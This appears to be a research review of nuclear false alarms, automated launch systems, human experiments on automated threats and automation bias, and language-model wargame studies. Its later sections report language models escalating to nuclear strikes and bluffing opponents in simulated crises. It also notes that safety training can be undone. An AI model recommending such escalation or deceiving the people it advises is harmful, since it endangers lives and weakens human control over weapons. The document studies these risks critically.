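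The alarms also raised the possibility that one side's mistake could trigger a mistake by the other. Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert and respond with one of their own. An unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The earlier hypothetical example, in which two rivals' automatic alerts confirm each other's errors, therefore raises the same concern, except that the process would happen faster.

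### Sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch in the United States, setting off an alarm in a bunker south of Moscow. The system then reported four more launches.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana and looked like rocket exhaust to the satellite's infrared sensor. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the sensor. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background light, but that night the angle let in far more of it.

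The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. He also knew the warning software unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining it, since it had entered service before it was fully ready.

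Petrov could not launch anything, and at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the warning. Soviet plans at the time called for retaliation only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if told an attack had begun. It is therefore uncertain how much depended on Petrov's decision.

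People stopped these false alarms in different ways. The commander at Volk Field made a phone call, the Americans in 1979 and 1980 compared sources, and Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. His reasoning would not have helped in 1979, when the screens showed far more than that. The American officers could check the warning against other sensors, but Petrov could not yet do so because Soviet radars would detect an attack only once the warheads had risen above the horizon.

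The 1983 false alarm occurred because the program encountered a situation its designers had not foreseen, which is similar to a common weakness of machine learning. Earlier satellite data used to train a model would probably not have included this glare either. To address this, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite in a different orbit the following year, so that at least one would always have a view free of reflections. Forden and colleagues add that Russia has since compiled a large record of natural phenomena that can fool its sensors. Such data could help a learned model reduce false alarms.

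### Computers that estimated intentions and prepared to retaliate

The Soviet Union also used a computer to judge whether an American first strike was becoming more likely. The KGB program, called VRYAN after the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", compared Soviet and American strength. A declassified 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a model with about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The model set American power at 100. Soviet experts considered their country safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

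VRYAN was an early predictive decision-support system with no connection to any weapon. Its main flaw was the assumption that a country's relative power showed how likely it was to be attacked. A country can become relatively weaker without its rival planning to attack, so even a perfect measure of power would have been a poor way to judge that risk.

The data had problems too. The KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that officers sent in alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. A model trained on such reports would have reflected Moscow's fears as well as American behaviour.

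Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", dealt with retaliation. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them and cut their links to their missiles before they could respond. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, whose experiments test such systems as tools of coercion, describe how it worked:

1. Someone turned the system on. It did not start itself.
2. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
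3. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

The officers in the bunker could then launch special rockets, which would transmit orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos. Perimeter automated the detection of an attack, the test of whether leaders were alive, and the transfer of authority. People still had to activate it beforehand and start the launch afterwards, so it could not begin a nuclear war on its own. But the officers would have had little independent information for questioning its assessment.

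Perimeter may have made a launch on a false warning less likely, because a leader who is confident of retaliation even after death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. However, it also created a risk that an explosion not caused by an attack and a communications failure, both during a crisis, could wrongly give launch authority to a few officers. Learned software could make the sensors more accurate or the errors harder to understand, but this risk existed without it.

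### The Patriot losses of 2003

Supervised automation has killed people in a conventional war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile and killed its crew of two. On 2 April, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot.

People supervised the system in both cases. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that its training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

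The board also compared the number of targets with the number of friendly flights. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misidentified only one flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets, almost half as many as the real ones. Nuclear warning has the same problem because real attacks are much rarer than harmless events, as in the earlier example of a very accurate model.

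The comparison with nuclear launch is otherwise loose. A Patriot crew that waits too long may die, and the system has to fire quickly to be useful, whereas a government with secure nuclear forces can wait. The losses are better evidence about conventional battles between nuclear-armed states. If similar software shot down a Russian or Chinese aircraft by mistake, it could trigger escalation even though no nuclear weapons were involved in the incident.

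### Organisations and politics as causes

Sagan's 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*, argues that such incidents come from the way organisations work. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a system with many parts that interact in unexpected ways and little slack between steps, some serious failures are to be expected even if everyone is competent. Adding a safeguard can make matters worse, as happened with NORAD's line-checking message, because the safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others.

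GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, supports part of this account. Eight contractors and four Air Force offices had developed NORAD's computer system, which had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. The auditors blamed this fragmented management for delays and poor performance, but traced the false alarms to procedural errors and inadequate checks on outgoing messages.

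Sagan criticises officials for blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced test and so avoiding the question of why the organisation had let such small faults spread. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he also argues that the same alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

After these false alarms, the military built a separate test facility for $16 million, changed the format of the line-checking message, and gave NORAD a display of its own outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command had previously told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first. Even so, GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

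Caitlin Talmadge argues that politics is the main cause of escalation. *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the source of the idea that technology is an intervening variable, examines whether technology drives escalation in a war that would otherwise have stayed limited. In three Cold War cases, Talmadge finds that technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient.

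In 1954, NATO adopted MC 48, a strategy that relied on massive nuclear retaliation. A review in South Asian Voices treats this as evidence against the view that technology drives escalation, because NATO made the threat while the means to carry it out were still rudimentary, and policymakers became more cautious about escalation as the technology improved. Talmadge also argues that leaders who want to escalate may look for technology that lets them, so the desire to escalate may come before the technology.

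Talmadge gives technology a larger role in inadvertent escalation, especially when it makes striking first seem advantageous. That is the main fear about AI and counterforce, so the study gives only limited reassurance about it. MC 48 was also a plan for a war that never happened, so it shows what NATO threatened and when, but not how leaders would have behaved had the war been fought.

The review applies the argument to India and Pakistan. In the 1999 Kargil conflict, Pakistan used an old operational plan, even though both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. In 2019, India bombed targets in Pakistan although, as its prime minister later said, it lacked an advanced fighter jet. Both cases fit Talmadge's view, but the reviewer warns that short distances, mistrust and unequal power may give technology a more independent role in South Asia than it had between the superpowers.

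Sagan and Talmadge are compatible because they explain different events. Sagan's Duluth alarm happened without anyone deciding to escalate, while Talmadge's case of MC 48 involved a decision that did not depend on a faulty component. Neither treats a device alone as a sufficient cause. Talmadge's finding still allows for new risks from AI, because a pathway to escalation meets the test for a new risk if the escalation would not have happened without the technology, even if it also required a political dispute.

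### A selective record

The known cases are the ones that someone recorded and later released. An alarm on 28 May 1980, a forerunner of the two in June, became public only in 2012. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) published records of another from October 1979, when a radar wrongly reported a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Soviet records are much sparser. Even famous details can be uncertain. The Archive's 2012 account places a 3 a.m. phone call to Carter's national security adviser in November 1979, while Podvig connects it with June 1980.

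This selection makes it hard to tell how reliable people are. Famous near misses make a typical alarm seem more dangerous than it is, because nobody writes about the alarms that crews dismissed in seconds. They may also understate the total danger, because some serious incidents remain secret and few historians would have survived to study an alarm that led to nuclear war.

Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 to assess possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached a higher level, the threat assessment conference. A falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch caused two of them, and NORAD's computers caused the other two. No alarm reached the final level, which includes the president. NORAD thought that computer or communications faults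 sent false information two or three times a year, but it kept no records of them before June 1980.

Four correct decisions are too few to establish a high success rate. If officers wrongly believed one serious alarm in three, they would still judge four in a row correctly about 20 per cent of the time. Later researchers have used such counts in models of the probability of nuclear war, but the counts describe one country, one set of equipment and mostly calm periods.

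### Old pathways and possible new ones

The historical record best supports the view that AI would worsen existing risks. False messages, test data that looked real, sensors misled by natural phenomena, crews that trusted software too much and computers that gave leaders misleading estimates all predate modern AI. Whether AI makes such failures more frequent or harder to catch is a separate question. Unexplained failures also occurred in systems without learned models. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure behind the false alarm of November 1979.

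None of these systems learned from data, so their history cannot rule out a new risk from systems that do. The 1979 case still suggests what a new failure might look like. The false attack looked realistic, and officers rejected it because some sensor data reached them without passing through the computer that was wrong. That check would fail if every source passed through the same poisoned model.

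Structural changes also happened without AI. The Soviets built Perimeter because they feared losing their leaders. Blair argued that US safeguards weakened after war plans in the late 1970s included an option to launch while under attack, because officers might no longer wait for confirmation that an attack was real. This made an ordinary false alarm more dangerous. If AI leads states to adopt similar postures, the effect will be familiar, but it could spread to countries such as China that have been less exposed to it.

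## Experiments with people

The Soviet Union built Perimeter for retaliation, but a state could also use an automated launch system to win a conflict it had started. For example, it might invade a neighbour and announce that a computer would fire a nuclear weapon if anyone came to the neighbour's defence. There is no historical data on such threats, so researchers have described one to politicians and members of the public and asked how they would respond. Other experiments test how readily people take a machine's advice, what they do with a cyber weapon that can disable a rival's nuclear command, and how they react to losing a drone.

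### Why giving up control might make a threat believable

If a leader threatens a nuclear-armed state with nuclear attack, the target may assume that the leader is bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". The leader creates a risk that a nuclear war will start without anyone choosing to start it, and leaves the target to decide whether to live with that risk.

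Schwartz and Horowitz retell Schelling's example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But if one moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in before it happens.

Suppose, using invented numbers to illustrate how this could work between states, that giving in would do the target 10 units of harm and a nuclear attack would do it 1,000. Resisting makes sense only if it raises the chance of an attack by less than 1 percentage point. The target might estimate the added risk at half a point, or 5 units of expected harm, if a human leader controls the weapons, and so resist, but at 5 points, or 50 units, if a computer controls them, and so give in. But if the computer would be just as likely to fire by mistake after the target gave in, the target would have no reason to give in unless the threatening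 state then switched the computer off.

Leaders can already create such a risk by putting missiles on high alert, letting junior commanders fire them, or staking their reputation on a public promise. In each case a person must still choose to launch, and may refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated system goes further, because a program fires when its conditions are met, however disastrous the result. They compare using one to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

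The comparison is imperfect because the other driver can see the steering wheel on the road, while a rival cannot easily see whether a launch system is on or has a hidden override. Political scientists also disagree about whether nuclear threats achieve anything beyond self-defence. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence that they do. Sceptics often point to the 1999 Kargil conflict, when Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not persuade India to give up territory that Pakistani troops had occupied.

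### A threat to Britain over Estonia

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) sets its experiments in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

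In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. Participants then estimated how likely Russia was to fire if NATO crossed this line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

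Each member of the public read only one of the two versions. The British Members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were too few of them to split into groups. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia fires if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher | higher | no significant difference (about 39% for both) |
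| Support for crossing the line | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance that Russia fires by mistake | 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference (28% against 26%) |

The experiment randomly assigned each member of the public to read one version, so the two groups should have been alike in their politics, their fear of Russia and everything else. The wording about automation therefore very likely caused the 12-point difference. But in the scenario, intelligence agencies had removed any doubt that the system was on. A real government would have to guess whether the system was on, and the effect might shrink or disappear.

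The first study also told participants in the automated group that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this statement from the later studies because it might have exaggerated the contrast. Without it, the public still found the automated threat more believable, but any effect on willingness to fight was indistinguishable from chance.

Even in the first study, between 42 and 47 per cent of people still supported crossing the line, although automation raised the share strongly opposed from 11 to 20 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to backfire by making people more afraid of Russia, keener on military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, but it had no significant effect on any of these. Fear of Russia was already high and support for disarmament already low after any nuclear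 threat, which left little room for change.

The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to cross the line without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was unprecedented. The study did not test either explanation. In a sample of 117, a shift of 9 percentage points is about ten people.

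In the first study, automation raised the estimated chance of an accidental launch by about as much if NATO held back (13 points) as if it crossed the line (12 points). By Schelling's logic, the automated threat should have given people no extra reason to back down, unless they expected Russia to switch the system off in return. Some may have expected this, or the idea of a computer with nuclear weapons may simply have frightened them.

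An earlier version of the paper also reports how people reacted to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 34 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat that Putin controlled and 39 per cent after the automated one. Nearly all of this small increase came from making the threat explicit, which requires no technology. However, participants always read the vague warning first, so some of the change may come from answering the same question again.

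*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an August article on the website War on the Rocks, describes the automated threats as more credible and says they made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first sample of the public clearly showed both effects. The journal paper is more cautious and concludes from the MPs' estimates that the incentive to automate nuclear launch is somewhat limited.

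### Taking a machine's advice

Most military AI will advise people rather than fire weapons, so it matters how often people accept bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden military aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was equally likely to be right or wrong.

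People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The score for background combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

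The curve is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. Changing an answer is not always a mistake, because half of the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn could randomly assign the advice but not people's background in AI, so those with high scores may have differed in other ways. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the sample included few real experts.

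Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with little background in AI were right about half the time when they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with more background.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

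These percentages understate the problem, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this information made little difference to civilians.

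Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, which would be encouraging, since armed forces can control how they train people. But the difference could also arise because West Point selects its cadets, or because they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. Giving AI training to a randomly chosen half of a class of cadets would test the education explanation better.

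People can also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. In their experiment, both groups failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people whose first answer already matched the AI's.

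The experiment may also make people look more careful than they would be in a warning centre, because its advice was wrong half the time, which gave participants good reason to check it. A nuclear warning crew may work for years with software that is almost always right. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software in this way. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the experiment, which is too short to develop that habit.

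A cadet working alone also doesn't have to follow orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military instructs its personnel, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than they should, accidents can follow even if no operator is biased. They suggest studying this with team experiments, and running similar tests with serving officers at different career stages.

### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

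Wargames come closer to how governments make decisions, because players have to argue with each other. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a three-hour game played by 580 people in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College and Stanford University. Most players were senior professionals from the military, government, industry or universities, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

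Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in security forces. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, though for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. Schneider and colleagues assigned these conditions at random.

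| Cyber weapon against the rival? | Own nuclear command vulnerable? | Teams that raised nuclear alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | none |
| No | No | 28% | none |

None of the teams in the third row used nuclear weapons, although they should have been the most likely to do so if vulnerability drove states to strike first. Many of their players said that the vulnerability had made them more cautious, and some doubted that their own weapons would work. This supports Kroenig's argument that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma.

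The teams with a cyber weapon took more risks. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of those with the weapon and no vulnerability of their own used it, and teams often combined cyberattacks with plans for air strikes or special forces raids on the neighbour's nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues attribute this risk-taking to overconfidence. The game involved no AI, but a government that believed its software had found every enemy missile launcher might be similarly confident. The evidence on nuclear use is thin, however, because each group had only about 29 teams, so 21 per cent is about six teams.

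To make sure they could still retaliate, many of the vulnerable teams also took the dangerous step of automating the launch or giving lower-level commanders authority to launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. This was in effect the kind of threat Schelling described, though no researcher had suggested it to the team.

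The game gives some experimental support to the theory that states loosen control over nuclear forces they fear losing. But the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon unusually powerful, and they acknowledge that such a weapon could exist only if a state had a highly centralised command system with few backups. A later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the greatest danger depends on how a network is structured. Centralised networks tempt a rival to attack deliberately, while complex networks that also serve conventional forces make inadvertent escalation more likely.

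Nobody played the neighbour, and the second scenario unfolded the same way whatever a team had done in the first. This made the teams easy to compare, but players never saw a rival respond to their nuclear alert and never learned from a mistake. In a real crisis, leaders exchange moves for days, and each side's caution or aggression changes what the other does next. The players also knew that nobody would die. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls on governments and funders to fund more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear decisions. Games with experts are slow and expensive, which is one reason researchers have also had language models play them.

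### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

Replacing crews with machines could make some crises less dangerous. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases differ in other ways, so they cannot show that the crew's presence caused Russia's stronger response.

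In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), national security professionals played games in which they responded to the shooting down of an American military aircraft. Each game was randomly assigned either a drone or an aircraft with a crew, and the rest of the scenario stayed the same. Players chose more restrained responses after losing a drone. A survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

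Lin-Greenberg gives two reasons why this might happen. Leaders who lose a drone have less need to weaken the enemy or prove their resolve, because the damage is smaller. They are also less angry, and anger makes people more willing to take risks for revenge. After Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Donald Trump gave a similar explanation, stressing that nobody had been on board.

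The drones in these games had remote human pilots. An attack on an autonomous drone should provoke a similar response, since its loss would not kill anyone either. But the games began after the aircraft had been sent, so they did not test whether states would send drones on more dangerous missions. If a state loses drones three times as often as crewed aircraft because it takes more risks with them, and each loss is a third as likely to cause escalation, the overall risk stays the same. The games also provide little evidence about what happens when an autonomous drone shoots and kills someone by mistake.

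### Is automated coercion a new risk?

An automated nuclear threat could lead to war in a way that the usual safeguards would not stop. If the software mistook a routine patrol for an attack, there would be no officer like Petrov to doubt the alarm and no leader to hesitate. This is a new pathway for any state that has always left the launch decision to a person, if pathways count as separate when they need different safeguards.

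An automated launch system does not require modern AI. A simple program could fire a missile whenever a radar detected aircraft crossing a line, and the Soviet Perimeter system automated several steps of a launch decades ago. Machine learning might distinguish strike aircraft from other planes more reliably, which could make a leader more willing to switch such a system on.

States have long tried to gain an advantage in bargaining by raising the risk of war, and the experiments fit better with the idea that automation makes this tactic somewhat easier. In the Estonia experiments, the effects of automation were modest and varied between samples. Automation did not make the threat more believable to MPs, whose views more closely resemble those of decision-makers.

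A structural change would require governments to act on this advantage. If one state won a confrontation by making an automated threat, others might build similar systems, either to make their own threats or to resist those of rivals. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. The wargame teams that automated their forces for protection show that coercion is not the only motive. But people's choices in a game are weak evidence of what governments would do, and neither experiment measured how a state would respond to a rival's automated system.

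Such a change would affect every pathway that begins with a false alarm. In the earlier invented example, a warning system produced five serious false alarms a year, and human checks stopped nearly all of them. If a state connected that system directly to a missile during a month-long crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about one in three. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the attack, with an error rate of one in 100, would reduce this to about one in 240. That is still an enormous risk to accept in a dispute over a piece of territory, so the leader would have a strong reason to install a secret override. A rival that suspects there is an override has less reason to give in.

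## Nuclear crises simulated with language models

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play through a crisis repeatedly and cheaply, and it writes down a reason for every move. Some researchers want to use such models in place of human players, which works only if the models behave as people would. Others want to know what the models would advise if a government consulted them in a crisis, so for these researchers any difference from human behaviour is itself a finding.

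### Eight countries run by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which language models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country had a short history, goals, and figures for attributes such as military capacity. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences at the end of each day. In any one simulation, the same model ran all eight countries. The researchers tested five models available in 2023, running each ten times in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack, and one with no incident.

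The researchers scored each action for severity, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model escalated at the start, even without an incident, and none showed a clear decline afterwards. In the scenario with no incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the jumps.

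Nuclear attacks were rare for every model except GPT-4-Base. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. GPT-3.5 launched about one per simulation, out of more than 500 actions by the eight countries, and Llama 2 launched about one every two or three simulations. About 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear. This early form of GPT-4 lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It does not represent the models that companies sell, but Rivera and colleagues warn that users can undo safety training fairly easily.

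This study had no human participants, though SIPRI's 2025 paper cites it as evidence that language models "often chose more escalatory options than human participants". Rivera and colleagues only remark that people in earlier wargames tended to be more cautious.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in the same wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. None of the 21 possible actions was nuclear. The models and experts agreed on about half of the actions but differed systematically on the rest, where the models could be more aggressive. How aggressive they were depended on the model and on whether the researchers asked it for a decision directly or had it write out a discussion between the players first. In these discussions the players hardly responded to each other, and the models failed to reflect the backgrounds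 and preferences the researchers had given the players.

SIPRI's sentence therefore seems to merge two studies, one that included nuclear weapons and one that included people. Together, the studies support the weaker claim that some models are more aggressive than experts in a non-nuclear crisis, and that some occasionally use nuclear weapons when a simulation gives them the option.

### Twenty-one crises between two nuclear powers

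*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses a game much closer to a nuclear crisis. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two invented powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played against each of the others six times and against itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose its actual move. The announcement could be a bluff. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, that ran from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each option but not the numbers the game used to score it.

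The table shows how far up the ladder each model went. Each played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Highest step reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of an all-out nuclear attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

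Models reached all-out war three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a side took a nuclear step, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher, without telling the opponent that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, but the rule turned both into attacks on cities. Some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, but the main text makes clear that it did not.

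Press reports said that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the games. Payne's paper gives that figure for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, for example by announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. It gives the same figure for the share with "tactical nuclear use", which Payne counts as any step from a limited nuclear strike upwards. However, two of the higher steps are only threats to destroy cities, and Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

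The press figure therefore has some basis in the paper, but it is an upper limit on the share of games with a real strike. It is higher than the figures for individual models because it counts a game even if only one side escalated that far.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every time it played another model. When there was a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75 per cent of them. The average severity of Claude's and Gemini's moves was about the same with or without a deadline.

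In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then ordered tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2 often made threats without carrying them out, and had predicted a conventional attack. Testing GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have made it look cautious.

The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because those games also had more alarming stories, such as a plot to overthrow the player's government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the two, but says that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of one alarming story, before the game enforced a deadline. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but the paper gives no figures for those rounds.

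After a move at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the opponent backed down by choosing a lower step on the next turn only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest step any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

### What the game rewarded

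The rules explain part of this behaviour. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side that made a concession would therefore lose ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but there was no penalty for destroyed cities. An all-out attack led to mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn.

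A player who is behind on the last turn of such a game has little to lose by using a nuclear weapon, whereas a real leader in that position could still lose the country's cities. The rules also gave threats to destroy cities their full weight only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted to make such a threat at full weight had a reason to use one first.

Some scenarios also encouraged escalation. Gemini chose all-out war in one where players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Given that premise, attacking was the obvious choice. In another scenario, players were told that they had to consider all options when the alternative was national annihilation.

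Because of these rules and prompts, the game is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all played under the same rules. Claude escalated steadily in both kinds of game, while GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint until it had a deadline. Even these differences are uncertain, because each model appeared only 14 times, spread over seven scenarios.

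The models were also playing assigned roles. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When playing this leader, Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, and Claude wrote much the same. Both were partly repeating their instructions. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, so the role cannot fully explain their behavior.

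Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, and did not tell them they were in a simulation. The models still escalated, although they may have responded as if the prompt were fiction. Role-playing is also less of an objection for some military uses, such as when a planner asks a model to imitate an enemy leader. The planner wants the model to role-play, but would have to worry if it made every leader more aggressive than the real one.

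### Asking for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 151 short scenarios instead of a game. The team, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 76 scenarios about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each escalation scenario, a model had to recommend one of five options to a nuclear-armed state: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force.

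The researchers made each of the nine nuclear-armed states the decision-maker in turn. In some versions, they added that the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers across all topics.

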